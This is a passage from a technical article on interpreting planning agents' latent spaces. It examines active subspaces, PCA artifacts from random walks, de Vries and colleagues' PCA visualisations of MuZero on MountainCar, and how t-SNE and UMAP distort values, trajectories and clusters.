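Some functions have no active subspace. Constantine and Diaz give the example ‖x‖², the squared length, on a box centred at zero, where all the eigenvalues are equal and no direction is better than another. The earlier value function V(z) = −50(z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄²) is of this kind.

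The result also depends on where the states lie. If they fill the box from 0 to 1 evenly instead, V falls on average as all four coordinates increase together, and this diagonal direction accounts for 81 percent of the sum of the eigenvalues. Projecting the states onto the diagonal separates A from B, but it merges (1, 1, 0, 0), whose value is −100, with (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whose value is −50.

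The sample also has to be large enough, and *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (Constantine and Gleich, 2014) addresses how large. The error in the estimated subspace shrinks as the gap between the last kept eigenvalue and the first discarded one grows, so Constantine and Diaz recommend choosing the number of dimensions so that the cutoff falls at the largest gap. Without a gap, the computed directions may result from chance in the sampling.

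This method works less well when V drops sharply than when it slopes gradually. If V is nearly flat on both sides of a narrow drop, most of the sampled gradients are close to zero and few or none come from the drop. Constantine and colleagues warn that samples may miss the important directions when a function varies only in a small part of its domain. MountainCar's true value function has such a drop, between states from which the car just clears the hill and states from which it just fails and rolls back.

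Active subspaces, like principal components, change when the latent space is rescaled. Stretching one direction a hundredfold makes PCA rank it higher, but active subspace analysis ranks it lower because the mean squared slope along it falls by a factor of 10,000. Rescaling the latent states to have variance 1 in every direction before computing C removes this dependence.

Finally, a subspace chosen for V shows only V. *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) addresses functions with several outputs, such as the policy. The dynamics are harder to include, because the next point in the picture may depend on coordinates that have no effect on the present value. One could add to C the gradients of the value after one imagined step, V(g_z(z, a)), for each action a. This would include directions that affect the value one step later, but later steps may add more,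 and the directions soon outnumber the dimensions of the picture.

### Curves that PCA draws from random walks

When a planning agent's latent states form a path, PCA can give that path a regular shape that has nothing to do with the agent. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) generated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Projected onto pairs of principal components, the walk formed smooth Lissajous figures, the looping curves made by plotting one wave against another.

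They derived the shapes for long walks in spaces with far more dimensions than steps. After n steps in total, the position at step t along the kth component is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and the component's share of the variance is

$$\rho_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first component therefore follows half a cosine wave and the second a full one. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the plot of the second against the first is a parabola. The formula gives the first component 61 percent of the variance and the second 15 percent. A plot of these two components can keep about three quarters of the variance and show a clean arc even when the path has no structure beyond the fact that each point lies one step from the last.

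Researchers have used PCA to plot the path that a network's weights take during training. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the path of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, with random walks. The two looked much alike, except that the first component had an even larger share of the variance for the classifier, which suggests a steady drift in one direction.

The result holds only when the steps vary in many more directions than there are steps. The small MountainCar agents, with 4 or 8 latent dimensions, don't meet this condition, but a few hundred steps through the Atari agent's 9,216-dimensional latent space might. A useful control is to run PCA on both the agent's path and a random walk with the same number of steps and step covariance. Only features that the random walk lacks, such as a return to an earlier region, can count as evidence about the agent.

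### When a latent space is a linear copy of the true state

Linear projections would be much easier to interpret if the latent state were a linear function of the environment's true variables, such as position and velocity. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves when this happens for LeJEPA, a method that trains an encoder without rewards or labels. Training pulls together the representations of related observations, such as nearby video frames, and pushes the overall distribution of representations towards a standard Gaussian.

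The theorem assumes that the true variables s are independent and Gaussian and that each one changes between observations by the rule s′ = ρs + noise, with ρ between 0 and 1. The best possible encoder then outputs Qs, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The proof splits each output of the encoder into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The correlation between one observation and the next is ρ for the linear part, ρ² for the quadratic part and ρ³ for the cubic part. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any non-linear part therefore lowers the total correlation, and training penalizes it. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent, stationary variables and additive noise, a linear result is guaranteed only for Gaussian variables.

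Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles from a Gaussian distribution, a linear function of the angles explained up to 95 percent of the variance (R²) of the learned representation. When the images came from 10,000 episodes of a reinforcement learning agent, the linear fit never explained more than 50 percent. Predicting the angles from the representation worked better, explaining about 80 percent of the variance for both joints at the best spacing between frames. Klindt and colleagues point out that the agent's episodes broke several assumptions, since the angles were not Gaussian, the two joints moved at different rates, and the angles wrapped around at their limits.

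MuZero's loss contains neither of LeJEPA's two terms, and MuZero trains on its own goal-directed play, which resembles the second data set more than the first. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a linear copy of position and velocity in MuZero's latent space. Even where the theorem applies, PCA has no basis for ranking directions, because a standard Gaussian has the same variance in all of them. A two-dimensional plot would show both variables if there were only two, up to a rotation or reflection, but if there were ten, chance differences in the sample would determine which two components PCA put first.

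## What did principal components show in a trained MuZero agent?

De Vries and colleagues presented *Visualizing MuZero Models* as a workshop poster at the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. To find out how a value-equivalent model arranges situations in its latent space, they trained small agents and plotted the agents' latent spaces with PCA.

### The agents and their pictures

The agents learned MountainCar and CartPole, in which the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Their search ran 11 simulations per move, compared with 50 in DeepMind's Atari agent. Each MountainCar agent played 20,000 episodes, and its training unrolled g three steps at a time.

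All the latent-space pictures come from MountainCar, where a grid of positions and velocities covers every possible situation. De Vries and colleagues ran the encoder on the whole grid, computed the principal components of the resulting latent states and plotted the first three. They colored each point by the value f returns there. In a blog post about the project, de Vries and Voskuil describe this color as roughly the number of steps the agent needs to reach the top of the hill. It is only rough because the agents discount later rewards with γ = 0.997. With a reward of −1 per step, a state 100 steps from the top has a value of about −86.5.

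The grid weights every combination of position and velocity equally, including some the car can never reach, such as full speed to the right at the left-hand wall. These combinations influence the principal components even though the agent never trained on them.

A series of pictures follows one agent with L = 4 through training. At the start, its latent states all lay in nearly the same place, and the agent chose its actions almost at random. The states then spread out until they filled the latent space. De Vries and colleagues also plotted the distribution of each of the four coordinates separately, and these plots show the same expansion, so it is not a product of the projection. They also have bulges near 0 and 1, which come from MuZero's rescaling.

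### What three components leave out

According to de Vries and Voskuil, the first three components account for about 90 percent of the variance. This is less impressive than it sounds for an agent with L = 4, because the three largest of four components always account for at least 75 percent, even if the latent states vary equally in every direction. If the three kept directions share the 90 percent equally, the standard deviation along the discarded direction is still 58 percent of that along each kept one. With L = 8, the minimum for three components is 37.5 percent, so one could infer more about the shape of the latent space from a 90 percent share.

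De Vries and Voskuil concede that the picture is "unfaithful to the actual space in which MuZero functions", since that space has all L dimensions. But in the same post they write that linear projections let them "preserve both global and local semantics". That claim is too strong if "semantics" includes values and transitions, which a linear projection may not preserve.

De Vries and colleagues also published an interactive viewer for MountainCar models, which they report gave them more insight than flat images. Rotating a three-dimensional plot can separate points that overlap on the screen, but it can't restore a component that PCA has discarded.

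De Vries and colleagues gave two reasons for not using Atari games. First, planning with even 11 simulations per step makes an episode take at least 11 times as long. Second, people can visualize only three dimensions, and the researchers thought it would not make sense to map an Atari agent's representation to so few. The second reason implies that the small size of the latent space does more than PCA's linearity to keep their plots accurate. A three-dimensional PCA plot of DeepMind's Atari agent would be just as linear, but it would discard 9,213 of the 9,216 directions. Guei, Ju and colleagues later used PCA on Go, Gomoku and Atari agents in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), but they projected observations decoded from the latent states rather than the latent states themselves.

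### The state grid as a curved sheet

De Vries and colleagues marked the grid with vertical bars, each covering a narrow range of positions, and kept the markings in the latent plot to see what the encoder does to the grid. The grid appeared there as a curved sheet, with some parts stretched and others compressed. They concluded that MuZero largely recovers the true state space without being explicitly trained to.

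The picture supports much of this. Where the sheet does not cross itself in the picture, the encoder has kept position and velocity distinguishable. The curvature is real, because linear projections keep straight lines straight. If the axes of the plot share one scale, the stretched parts are at least as long in the latent space as they appear. The compressed parts are less certain. They may look narrow only because they run along a discarded direction, like a sheet of paper seen almost edge-on.

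The word "recovers" may overstate what the agent achieved, because the encoder's inputs were the position and velocity themselves. The network only had to avoid merging different inputs to produce a curved copy of the grid. Recovering the same two variables from screen images would have been much harder. But the encoder could have discarded information, for instance by arranging all situations along a single curve in order of value. It kept both variables, which makes sense because the dynamics depend on them.

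The two-dimensional sheet also makes the coloring more trustworthy. A curved surface can fit into three dimensions without overlapping itself, and if it does, each dot has exactly one correct color even though the picture omits a dimension. This applies only to latent states on the sheet, which are the ones the encoder produces.

### Grouping by value or by closeness in steps

When de Vries and colleagues colored the true state grid by value, low and high values often lay side by side. In the latent picture, low values were grouped on the left and high values on the right. They explain this by "dynamic" distance, meaning that the encoder places states close together if the car can easily get from one to the other, and far apart otherwise.

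Under MountainCar's equations, neighbors on the grid can have very different values. For example, two cars at x = 0 might be moving right at 0.030 and 0.027, a difference of about 2 percent of the allowed range. With full throttle to the right, the faster car reaches the flag in 34 steps. The slower one stalls at about x = 0.29, rolls back, and has to go through the valley again, which takes dozens of extra steps. De Vries and Voskuil point out that a successful trajectory runs along a sharp edge of this kind, where one bad action can make the car lose its momentum.

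Orthogonal projection can shrink distances between points but never increase them, so the separation between low and high values is more reliable than the closeness within each group. But because the projection keeps about 90 percent of the variance, the broad left-to-right arrangement is unlikely to be an artifact of the projection.

It is harder to determine whether dynamic distance explains the arrangement. As de Vries and colleagues note, MountainCar has only one start region and one goal, so states that are close in steps also tend to have similar values. An encoder that grouped states purely by value would therefore produce much the same picture as one that grouped them by how quickly the car can get from one to another.

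One plausible reason for grouping by value alone is that the predicted value has to change by dozens of steps between two almost identical inputs. Unless the encoder moves those inputs apart, f needs a very steep slope to produce that change. This explanation does not require the encoder to represent how many steps lie between two states.

Steps are also an awkward measure of distance because the number of steps between two states depends on the direction of travel. If the faster car accelerates left for two steps, it can no longer clear the hill on that run, and getting back to the same position with enough speed takes dozens of steps. Straight-line distance in the latent space is the same in both directions, so it cannot equal both step counts. It could at most track a symmetric combination of them, such as the larger of the two.

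A version of MountainCar with a flag on each hill would distinguish the two explanations. A car five steps from the left flag and a car five steps from the right flag would have equal values but be many steps apart. The encoder should place these two states close together if it groups states by value, and far apart if it groups them by the number of steps between them. De Vries and colleagues did not run such an experiment, so their results support the claim that the encoder separates low from high values but do not establish why.

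### Imagined trajectories that leave the sheet

The grid picture shows only encoded latent states, but nearly all the latent states in a search tree come from g. To compare the two kinds, de Vries and colleagues took a successful episode and computed two trajectories from it. For the first, they encoded every real observation. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and then applied g repeatedly with the same actions:

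$$h(o_0),\,h(o_1),\,h(o_2),\dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad h(o_0),\;g_z(h(o_0),a_0),\;g_z(g_z(h(o_0),a_0),a_1),\dots$$

Both trajectories describe the same drive up the hill, but the unrolled one left the sheet and seemed to occupy a completely different region of the latent space. De Vries and colleagues report seeing this across different experiments and repetitions.

A linear projection supports this result better than any other in the pictures, because the projection cannot have created the gap and may well understate it. The axes came from the encoder's outputs alone, so if an unrolled trajectory strayed in a direction where those outputs hardly vary, the picture would not show it.

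The divergence is less clearly a fault in the model. De Vries and colleagues report that the values along the unrolled trajectory stay similar to those along the encoded one, although the picture does not show this. MuZero's loss requires only that the predictions agree. They suggest that the mismatch could still make planning unstable and waste the network's ability to generalize, since f and g have to learn the same situation in two places in the latent space.

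Because of this mismatch, position on the sheet is a poor guide to what an unrolled latent state represents. The nearest colored point on the sheet may come from a situation with a quite different value. The mismatch also means that the grouping described above applies only to encoded latent states.

### Two penalties that pull the trajectories together

De Vries and colleagues then tried to remove the mismatch by adding a penalty to MuZero's loss, multiplied by a weight ω. Their contrastive regularization measures the squared distance between each unrolled latent state and the encoding of the observation that the agent really made at that moment:

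$$\ell^c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert h(o_{t+k})-z_t^{k}\big\rVert^2$$

An encoder could reduce this sum to zero by giving every observation the same latent state. To prevent this, they blocked the gradient through the encodings of the later observations, so the penalty only moves the unrolled latent states towards the encoded ones. Calling this loss contrastive is slightly misleading, because contrastive losses usually also push apart the representations of different inputs, while this one only pulls matching representations together.

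Their decoding regularization adds a fourth network, d, which tries to recover the real observation from each unrolled latent state:

$$\ell^d=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert o_{t+k}-d(z_t^{k})\big\rVert^2$$

In MountainCar, d has to return the car's position and velocity. This forces the unrolled latent states to retain both variables but does not require those states to match the encoder's outputs. Suppose the encoder gives (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4) for some moment and g gives (0, 1, 0.8, 0.4). The contrastive penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. The decoding penalty is zero if d returns the right position and velocity from the second vector, however far that vector is from the first.

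In pictures of agents with L = 4 and L = 8, both penalties brought the two trajectories closer, and with the contrastive penalty they nearly coincided. De Vries and colleagues conclude that this can help people interpret the search.

Trajectories that look close in the pictures may not be close in the latent space. With L = 8, a three-dimensional picture discards five directions, and a difference of 0.2 along each of them produces a distance of 0.2√5, or about 0.45, that the picture does not show.

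The contrastive penalty is an independent reason to expect the two latent states to be close in the full latent space, because it covers all L coordinates. But training applied it over unrolls of only three steps, while a full episode lasts dozens. To test whether the states stay close, one can compute the distance between them in all L dimensions at every step and compare it with the typical distance between encoded latent states.

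### Effects on learning

On CartPole, neither penalty clearly improved on plain MuZero overall. De Vries and colleagues tested weights ω of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, unrolls of 1, 5 and 10 steps, and both latent sizes. They counted an agent as successful if it achieved the maximum reward of 500 in all ten test episodes. Plain MuZero succeeded about 75 percent of the time, while AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator, always succeeded. With the penalties, the success rate dipped at ω = 0.1.

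The MountainCar results are averages over ten repetitions with ω = 1. Both penalties sped up learning, especially the contrastive one, but AlphaZero was still clearly the fastest. All the agents eventually reached the same optimal performance.

De Vries and colleagues suggest that the penalties help when rewards are sparse. In CartPole, the agent soon receives rewards that reflect how well it is doing, whereas in MountainCar, every step gives the same negative reward until the car first reaches the flag. MountainCar's rewards therefore carry little information early on, while the penalties let the networks learn from every observation. This explanation is plausible, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of sparse rewards. The results also don't show that closer trajectories caused the faster learning, because the decoding penalty sped up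 learning too, without requiring the latent states to match.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had already added a reconstruction loss to MuZero. Performance changed relatively little, but initial learning was faster in every environment tested except Humanoid, a simulated body with many joints. Scholz, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Internal State Representations through Self-Supervision*, combined a reconstruction loss with a consistency loss and reported a significant improvement on standard control tasks.

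*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero with a consistency loss similar to the contrastive penalty. This loss compares latent states only after another network, the projector, has transformed them. The projector can map different latent states to the same output, so a low loss does not guarantee that the latent states themselves are close.

In a bachelor's thesis, *The impact of model learning losses on the sample efficiency of MuZero*, Popovici (2025) tested this consistency loss and a reconstruction loss separately on three Atari games, with about 100,000 steps of play per agent. The consistency loss helped in some games, the reconstruction loss helped in none, and the results depended heavily on each loss's weight. De Vries and colleagues tried only one weight on MountainCar, so their ranking of the two losses might change with another.

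### Playing without observations

De Vries and colleagues also tested the models without using a projection. They let trained MountainCar agents see the true state only once every n steps. Between observations, a "blindfolded" agent has to use its own model to estimate where the car is.

All the agents, including plain MuZero, still solved the task with one observation every ten steps. With longer gaps, every agent did worse except one with L = 4 and the contrastive penalty, which still succeeded with gaps of up to 200 steps. Episodes lasted at most 200 steps, so this agent could drive to the flag after seeing only the starting position. These results come from a single repetition, and de Vries and colleagues report strong variation between training runs, so another agent with the same settings might do much worse.

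The ten-step result shows that the agent can still choose good actions from plain MuZero's unrolled latent states, even though these states leave the sheet in the pictures. This is evidence that the states carry usable information about the situation. A viewer could not have learned that they do from their positions in the picture.

MountainCar is an easy test, though. An agent can solve it by always accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, which changes the action only a few times per episode. An agent that repeated its last action for ten steps would often be right, so a comparison with such an agent would show how much the model contributes. Even a gap of 200 steps is not very demanding, because the car always starts at rest within a narrow range of positions and its motion has no randomness. The agent only needs a sequence of actions that works from there. He and colleagues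 found on other tasks that a MuZero model can be much less accurate for policies that differ from those that produced its training data. Success with familiar actions is therefore weak evidence about the latent states that the agent reaches by unusual ones.

*Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) gave de Vries and colleagues the idea of withholding observations. The agents in that study had to cope with missing observations during training as well. They could still solve a harder version of CartPole, in which the agent first has to swing the pole up, when they saw only a tenth of the frames.

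Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside one of the learned models. In that model, the best policy balanced the pole at a tilt, which the real physics does not allow. The same policy could still swing up the real pole and balance it for a while. A model can therefore support good actions while misrepresenting the environment. This means the blindfold test gives evidence about whether unrolled latent states are useful for choosing actions, but it cannot confirm that a viewer has read their values or successors correctly.

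## How do t-SNE and UMAP change the apparent meaning of values and trajectories?

PCA applies one formula to every latent state, whereas two popular alternatives, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbor embedding, 2008) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection, 2018), arrange a fixed list of states without such a formula. They give each state a dot and move the dots until each has roughly the same neighbors in the picture as its state has in the latent space. This often separates groups that a linear projection would draw on top of each other, but it makes distances, gaps and directions much less meaningful.

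### How t-SNE places the dots

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the algorithm in full. Given n latent states, it has four steps.

1. Compute neighbor probabilities. For each latent state, the program divides a probability of 1 among all the others, using weights that fall off with distance along a Gaussian curve of width σ.
2. Set the widths. The user chooses a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbors that count. The program adjusts each state's σ until the entropy of its probabilities equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. A probability spread evenly over 30 states has a perplexity of exactly 30. States in crowded regions therefore get a small σ and isolated states a large one.
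3. Compute similarities in the picture. These depend on the distances between dots and follow a t-distribution, whose tails are much heavier than a Gaussian's.
4. Move the dots by gradient descent to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the similarities in the picture differ from those in the latent space.

With latent states $z_i$ and dots $y_i$, the formulas are

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{e^{-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{-\lVert z_i-z_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2}},\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{P_{j|i}+P_{i|j}}{2n},$$

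$$Q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}},\qquad \text{loss}=\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

The t-SNE loss is large if close neighbors end up far apart (large P, small Q). It is much smaller if distant states end up side by side, because the logarithm is multiplied by P, which is small for distant states.

t-SNE uses heavy tails because a latent state in many dimensions can have far more moderately distant neighbors than fit around a dot on a flat page. The tails let t-SNE place these neighbors further out, so moderate gaps in the latent space can become wide gaps in the picture. Suppose all the Gaussians have the same width σ, and two states one σ apart land one unit apart in the picture. To match the ratios between the Gaussian weights, states 2σ apart would have to land 2.8 units apart, and states 3σ apart 10.4 units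 apart.

### Why far distances vanish

Suppose a latent state has σ = 0.1. A state 0.1 away has a Gaussian weight of 0.61. At a distance of 0.5 (5σ), the weight is about 4×10⁻⁶, and at 1.0 (10σ), it is about 2×10⁻²².

During gradient descent, two dots attract each other if P is larger than Q and repel each other if P is smaller. For both distant states, P is so close to zero that only repulsion remains. The strength of the repulsion depends on where the dots currently lie in the picture, so the algorithm hardly distinguishes a state at distance 0.5 from one twice as far away. Any meaningful order among distant dots must come from chains of neighbors between them or from the initial layout.

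UMAP goes further. It links each state to its k nearest neighbors, 15 by default, and gives each link a weight v between 0 and 1. If neither of two states is among the other's nearest neighbors, their weight is exactly zero at any distance. As Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, UMAP then minimizes a cross-entropy between this graph and a similar one for the picture. For a pair whose similarity in the picture is w, the cost is

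$$-v\log w-(1-v)\log(1-w).$$

UMAP gives each pair of points its own loss term, whereas t-SNE divides every similarity by a total over all pairs. The methods are still closely related. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites a demonstration that changing one t-SNE setting, the exaggeration of the attraction between neighbors, produces a range of pictures that includes UMAP's. UMAP has become more popular in recent years, but van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) note in *Reviewer #2* that whether there is good reason to prefer it is still debated.

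### Smooth functions that look like plateaus

t-SNE can create a gap between groups that overlap in the data. Liu, Ma and Zhong (2024), in *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods*, ran t-SNE on 500 points drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clouds in a plane. t-SNE separated the clouds into two islands and pushed the points from the overlap to the islands' edges. Losing dimensions cannot explain this distortion, because the data already had only two, and PCA with two components would have shown them without distortion.

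Liu and colleagues located the break by adding one point and moving it in a straight line from the centre of one cloud to the centre of the other, keeping all the other dots fixed. Its dot jumped from one island to the other between 47 and 48 percent of the way. Around the midpoint, the loss has two widely separated minima, and moving the added point slightly changes which is lower.

Suppose the points were latent states whose value rose steadily from −90 at the first centre to −60 at the second. The states on either side of the jump would have values of −75.9 and −75.6, yet their dots would lie on different islands. Each dot would still have the correct color, but a viewer who saw one island mostly near −90 and another mostly near −60 could easily conclude that the value function had two plateaus with a cliff between them.

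A gap in a t-SNE plot may appear because t-SNE has split a smooth value function or because the function has a real cliff, as MountainCar's does. To judge which is more likely, a viewer has to compare the colors that represent value along the gap's facing edges. The colors nearly match if t-SNE has split a smooth function.

A low perplexity causes a different error. When Liu and colleagues reduced perplexity from 50 to 5, the same two clouds broke into many small clusters. In a plot of a value function, such clusters could look like separate plateaus.

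t-SNE can make the policy look more decisive than it is. Liu and colleagues also applied t-SNE to the internal features of an image classifier, and some images with mixed class probabilities appeared in compact, well-separated clusters. An agent's action probabilities resemble class probabilities, so a latent state with nearly equal probabilities for "left" and "right" could appear in a cluster of states that clearly favor "left". Coloring each dot by its action probabilities, instead of by the preferred action, would reveal the near-tie.

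### Steps that look like jumps

When a path crosses a break like this, one ordinary latent step looks like a long jump in the plot. Liu and colleagues found that t-SNE, run on 1,000 points with a perplexity of 150, split a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled into a spiral) into two disconnected pieces. The encoded states of the MountainCar agents also form a curved sheet. If t-SNE split that sheet, a viewer might think that accelerating for one step had an enormous effect, even though the latent states before and after were as close as any other consecutive pair in the episode.

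Arrow lengths are unreliable even away from a tear. At a low perplexity, when the added point moved between the clouds at constant speed, its dot stayed near one local minimum of the loss and then skipped to the next. An arrow's length therefore doesn't measure how far g moves the latent state, and the arrows' total length doesn't measure the length of the imagined trajectory.

The directions of the arrows also mean little. Rotating or reflecting the whole picture leaves the loss unchanged, and rotating a single well-separated cluster changes it very little. PCA draws identical shifts in latent space as parallel arrows of equal length, but t-SNE may draw them with different lengths and directions.

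### Adding unrolled latent states

The fibre criterion assumes a map p that gives every latent state a position in the picture, but t-SNE gives positions only to the points it was run on. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) consider "non-parametric" a more accurate name than "nonlinear" for methods that place the points directly. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, is also nonlinear, but its encoder gives a position to any new input.

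Every search by a planning agent creates new latent states. De Vries and colleagues could compute the principal components from encoded states and then project the unrolled states onto them. Standard t-SNE has to be run again on the old and new states together, which can redraw the entire picture. Comparing agents raises the same problem. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) used custom embeddings to keep the layout stable in *VISITOR*, a visual tool for examining reinforcement learning agents.

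How much the picture changes depends on what is added and where the new run starts. Liu and colleagues added a single point to several data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 points and restarted t-SNE from the old layout. On average, the existing dots moved by only 3 to 7 percent of the picture's size. This result justifies their method for the two clouds, which freezes the old dots and places the new one where its own part of the loss is smallest. The same method can place an unrolled latent state.

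A single added point can still make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two Gaussian clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE showed as two clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others. In so many dimensions, the average was closer to most points than their own neighbors were, so t-SNE gave it much of their neighbor probability and the two clusters disappeared. PCA placed the new point in the middle. One such point affected UMAP less, but several could change its clusters considerably. These results are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who tested ordinary additions, because Bergam and colleagues chose the point adversarially.

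t-SNE can also hide the most reliable finding of the MuZero study, that unrolled trajectories leave the sheet of encoded states. However far a latent state lies from all the others, its neighbor probabilities add up to 1, so its dot has to stay fairly close to some other dot. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large t-SNE picture at least one unit wide, no dot can be separated from the rest by more than about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In their experiments the separation was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. On a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent ones apart, while t-SNE mixed them with the others.

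MuZero's rescaling limits how extreme an outlier can be, because with L = 4 no two latent states can be more than 2 apart. The theorem therefore matters less here than t-SNE's tendency to place unusual points inside clusters. Liu and colleagues observed this tendency in the features of an image classifier. They gave it photographs of textures, a kind of image it had not trained on, and t-SNE placed some of them inside the clusters for deer, trucks and cars.

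A few unrolled latent states would probably join the islands of encoded states in the same way. A long unrolled trajectory might form its own island, since its states would be each other's neighbors. Whether a viewer notices the mismatch between unrolled and encoded states could therefore depend on the perplexity and the number of unrolled states plotted.

### How strong a cluster is

Two clearly separated clusters in the plot do not show how well separated the groups are in the latent space. Bergam and colleagues proved this using the first formula. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance between latent states multiplies both the numerator and denominator of $P_{j|i}$ by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, which cancels, so the probabilities and the plot stay the same.

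Suppose the squared distance is 1 between states in the same group and 9 between states in different groups, so the distances are 1 and 3. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance makes the distances 31.64 and 31.76, which are almost equal, but t-SNE still draws exactly the same clusters. The silhouette score, which compares distances within and between groups and has a maximum of 1, falls from 0.67 to 0.004.

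The construction requires many dimensions because it makes all the points nearly equidistant. In a latent space with L = 4, at most five points can be exactly equidistant, so the theorem does not apply to a MountainCar agent with thousands of plotted states. The theorem is more relevant to DeepMind's Atari agent, which has 9,216 latent dimensions. If the agent's latent states varied independently along thousands of directions, this variation would add roughly the same amount to every squared distance.

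Nearly equidistant data can also produce almost any picture. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1 percent, and got very different t-SNE layouts. UMAP was similarly unstable on the same data.

Bergam and colleagues note that ignoring a constant added to every squared distance may help by filtering out high-dimensional noise. In a planning agent, however, the variation filtered out may not be noise, because variance is a poor guide to relevance.

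### t-SNE maps of deep Q-networks

Researchers used t-SNE on game-playing agents several years before MuZero. A deep Q-network (DQN) takes recent screen images from a game and estimates the return from each possible action. It does not learn a dynamics function, so its internal states all come from screens the agent has seen. In 2015, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind mapped a DQN's states in Space Invaders and found that some screens that looked different but had similar predicted values lay close together.

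Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, extended this approach to Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. They recorded the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA, and applied t-SNE. They colored the dots by value, time and hand-written features such as the position of the ball, and drew arrows between successive states on a three-dimensional version of the map.

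In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In three of the map's clusters, the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, and in others the ball had passed through. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to dig the tunnel and then keep the ball above the bricks. One cluster contained states in which a bug in the emulator let the ball through before the tunnel was complete. The agent gave these states the same high values as other tunnel states. Coloring the map by time also showed that when few bricks were left, the agent kept returning to the same states, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern and hitting no bricks.

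In Seaquest, the player's submarine has to collect divers and surface before its oxygen runs out. The clusters differed in oxygen level and in whether the submarine had picked up a diver, but collecting a diver did not raise the predicted value. Zahavy and colleagues checked which pixels most affected the prediction. In some cases the network ignored the diver, and in others the agent shot at the diver as if it were an enemy. The pixel analysis and the agent's play were both evidence of the weakness suggested by the map, and neither depended on distances between dots.

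They also built a small decision process from the Atari maps, with 15 to 25 clusters as its states, and tested whether it described the agent. This model's values were very similar to the DQN's average value in each cluster, and none of 10,000 models with random clusters scored better on the chosen criteria.

This is weaker evidence for t-SNE than it appears. The clustering used the predicted value as well as the two t-SNE coordinates, so states in the same cluster should have similar values. Random clusters are also an easy baseline to beat. Clusters made from the original 512 numbers would have been a better comparison. Zahavy and colleagues tried the activations without t-SNE, but reported only that the t-SNE version was fast and gave nice results.

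In another test, they used the model to stop an episode when its transitions looked more like those of low-scoring episodes than high-scoring ones. In Breakout, the episodes that continued to the end scored on average 36 percent above the average for all episodes. The difference was 20 percent in Seaquest and 4.7 percent in Pacman. This suggests that the transitions between clusters contained information about coming failures, at least in Breakout and Seaquest. It doesn't show that handing over control would have improved the score, because the comparison leaves out the stopped episodes.

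### The defence of neighbor maps

In their review, de Bodt and colleagues compare t-SNE maps to microscopes and telescopes, which reveal things that researchers then have to investigate by other means. They report that their own maps exposed clusters of retracted papers, an unexpected common precursor of two cell types, and duplicated samples. They add that sorting data into clusters can distort them more than a two-dimensional map does, since it replaces continuous variation with a few categories.

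The DQN maps support this defence. A cluster pointed to an emulator bug that few people would have thought to look for among 120,000 Breakout states, and the game screens could then confirm it. A claim that one cluster is "twice as far" from the start as another would have no such support outside the picture.

Starting both t-SNE and UMAP from a PCA layout reduces part of the instability. According to Jeon and colleagues, Kobak and coauthors recommended this and showed that the starting layout severely affects how faithful the final picture is. A PCA layout contains information about large distances, which random starting positions lack. But the loss still barely distinguishes one large distance from another, so the arrangement of islands becomes more informative but isn't guaranteed to be accurate.

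Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that the early phase of the algorithm draws the points of a well-separated cluster together. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (2018) pointed out that this did not rule out different clusters collapsing into each other, and then ruled it out for a broad class of well-separated clusters. These results mean that clearly separated groups produce islands, but islands can also appear without clearly separated groups, as the two overlapping clouds show.

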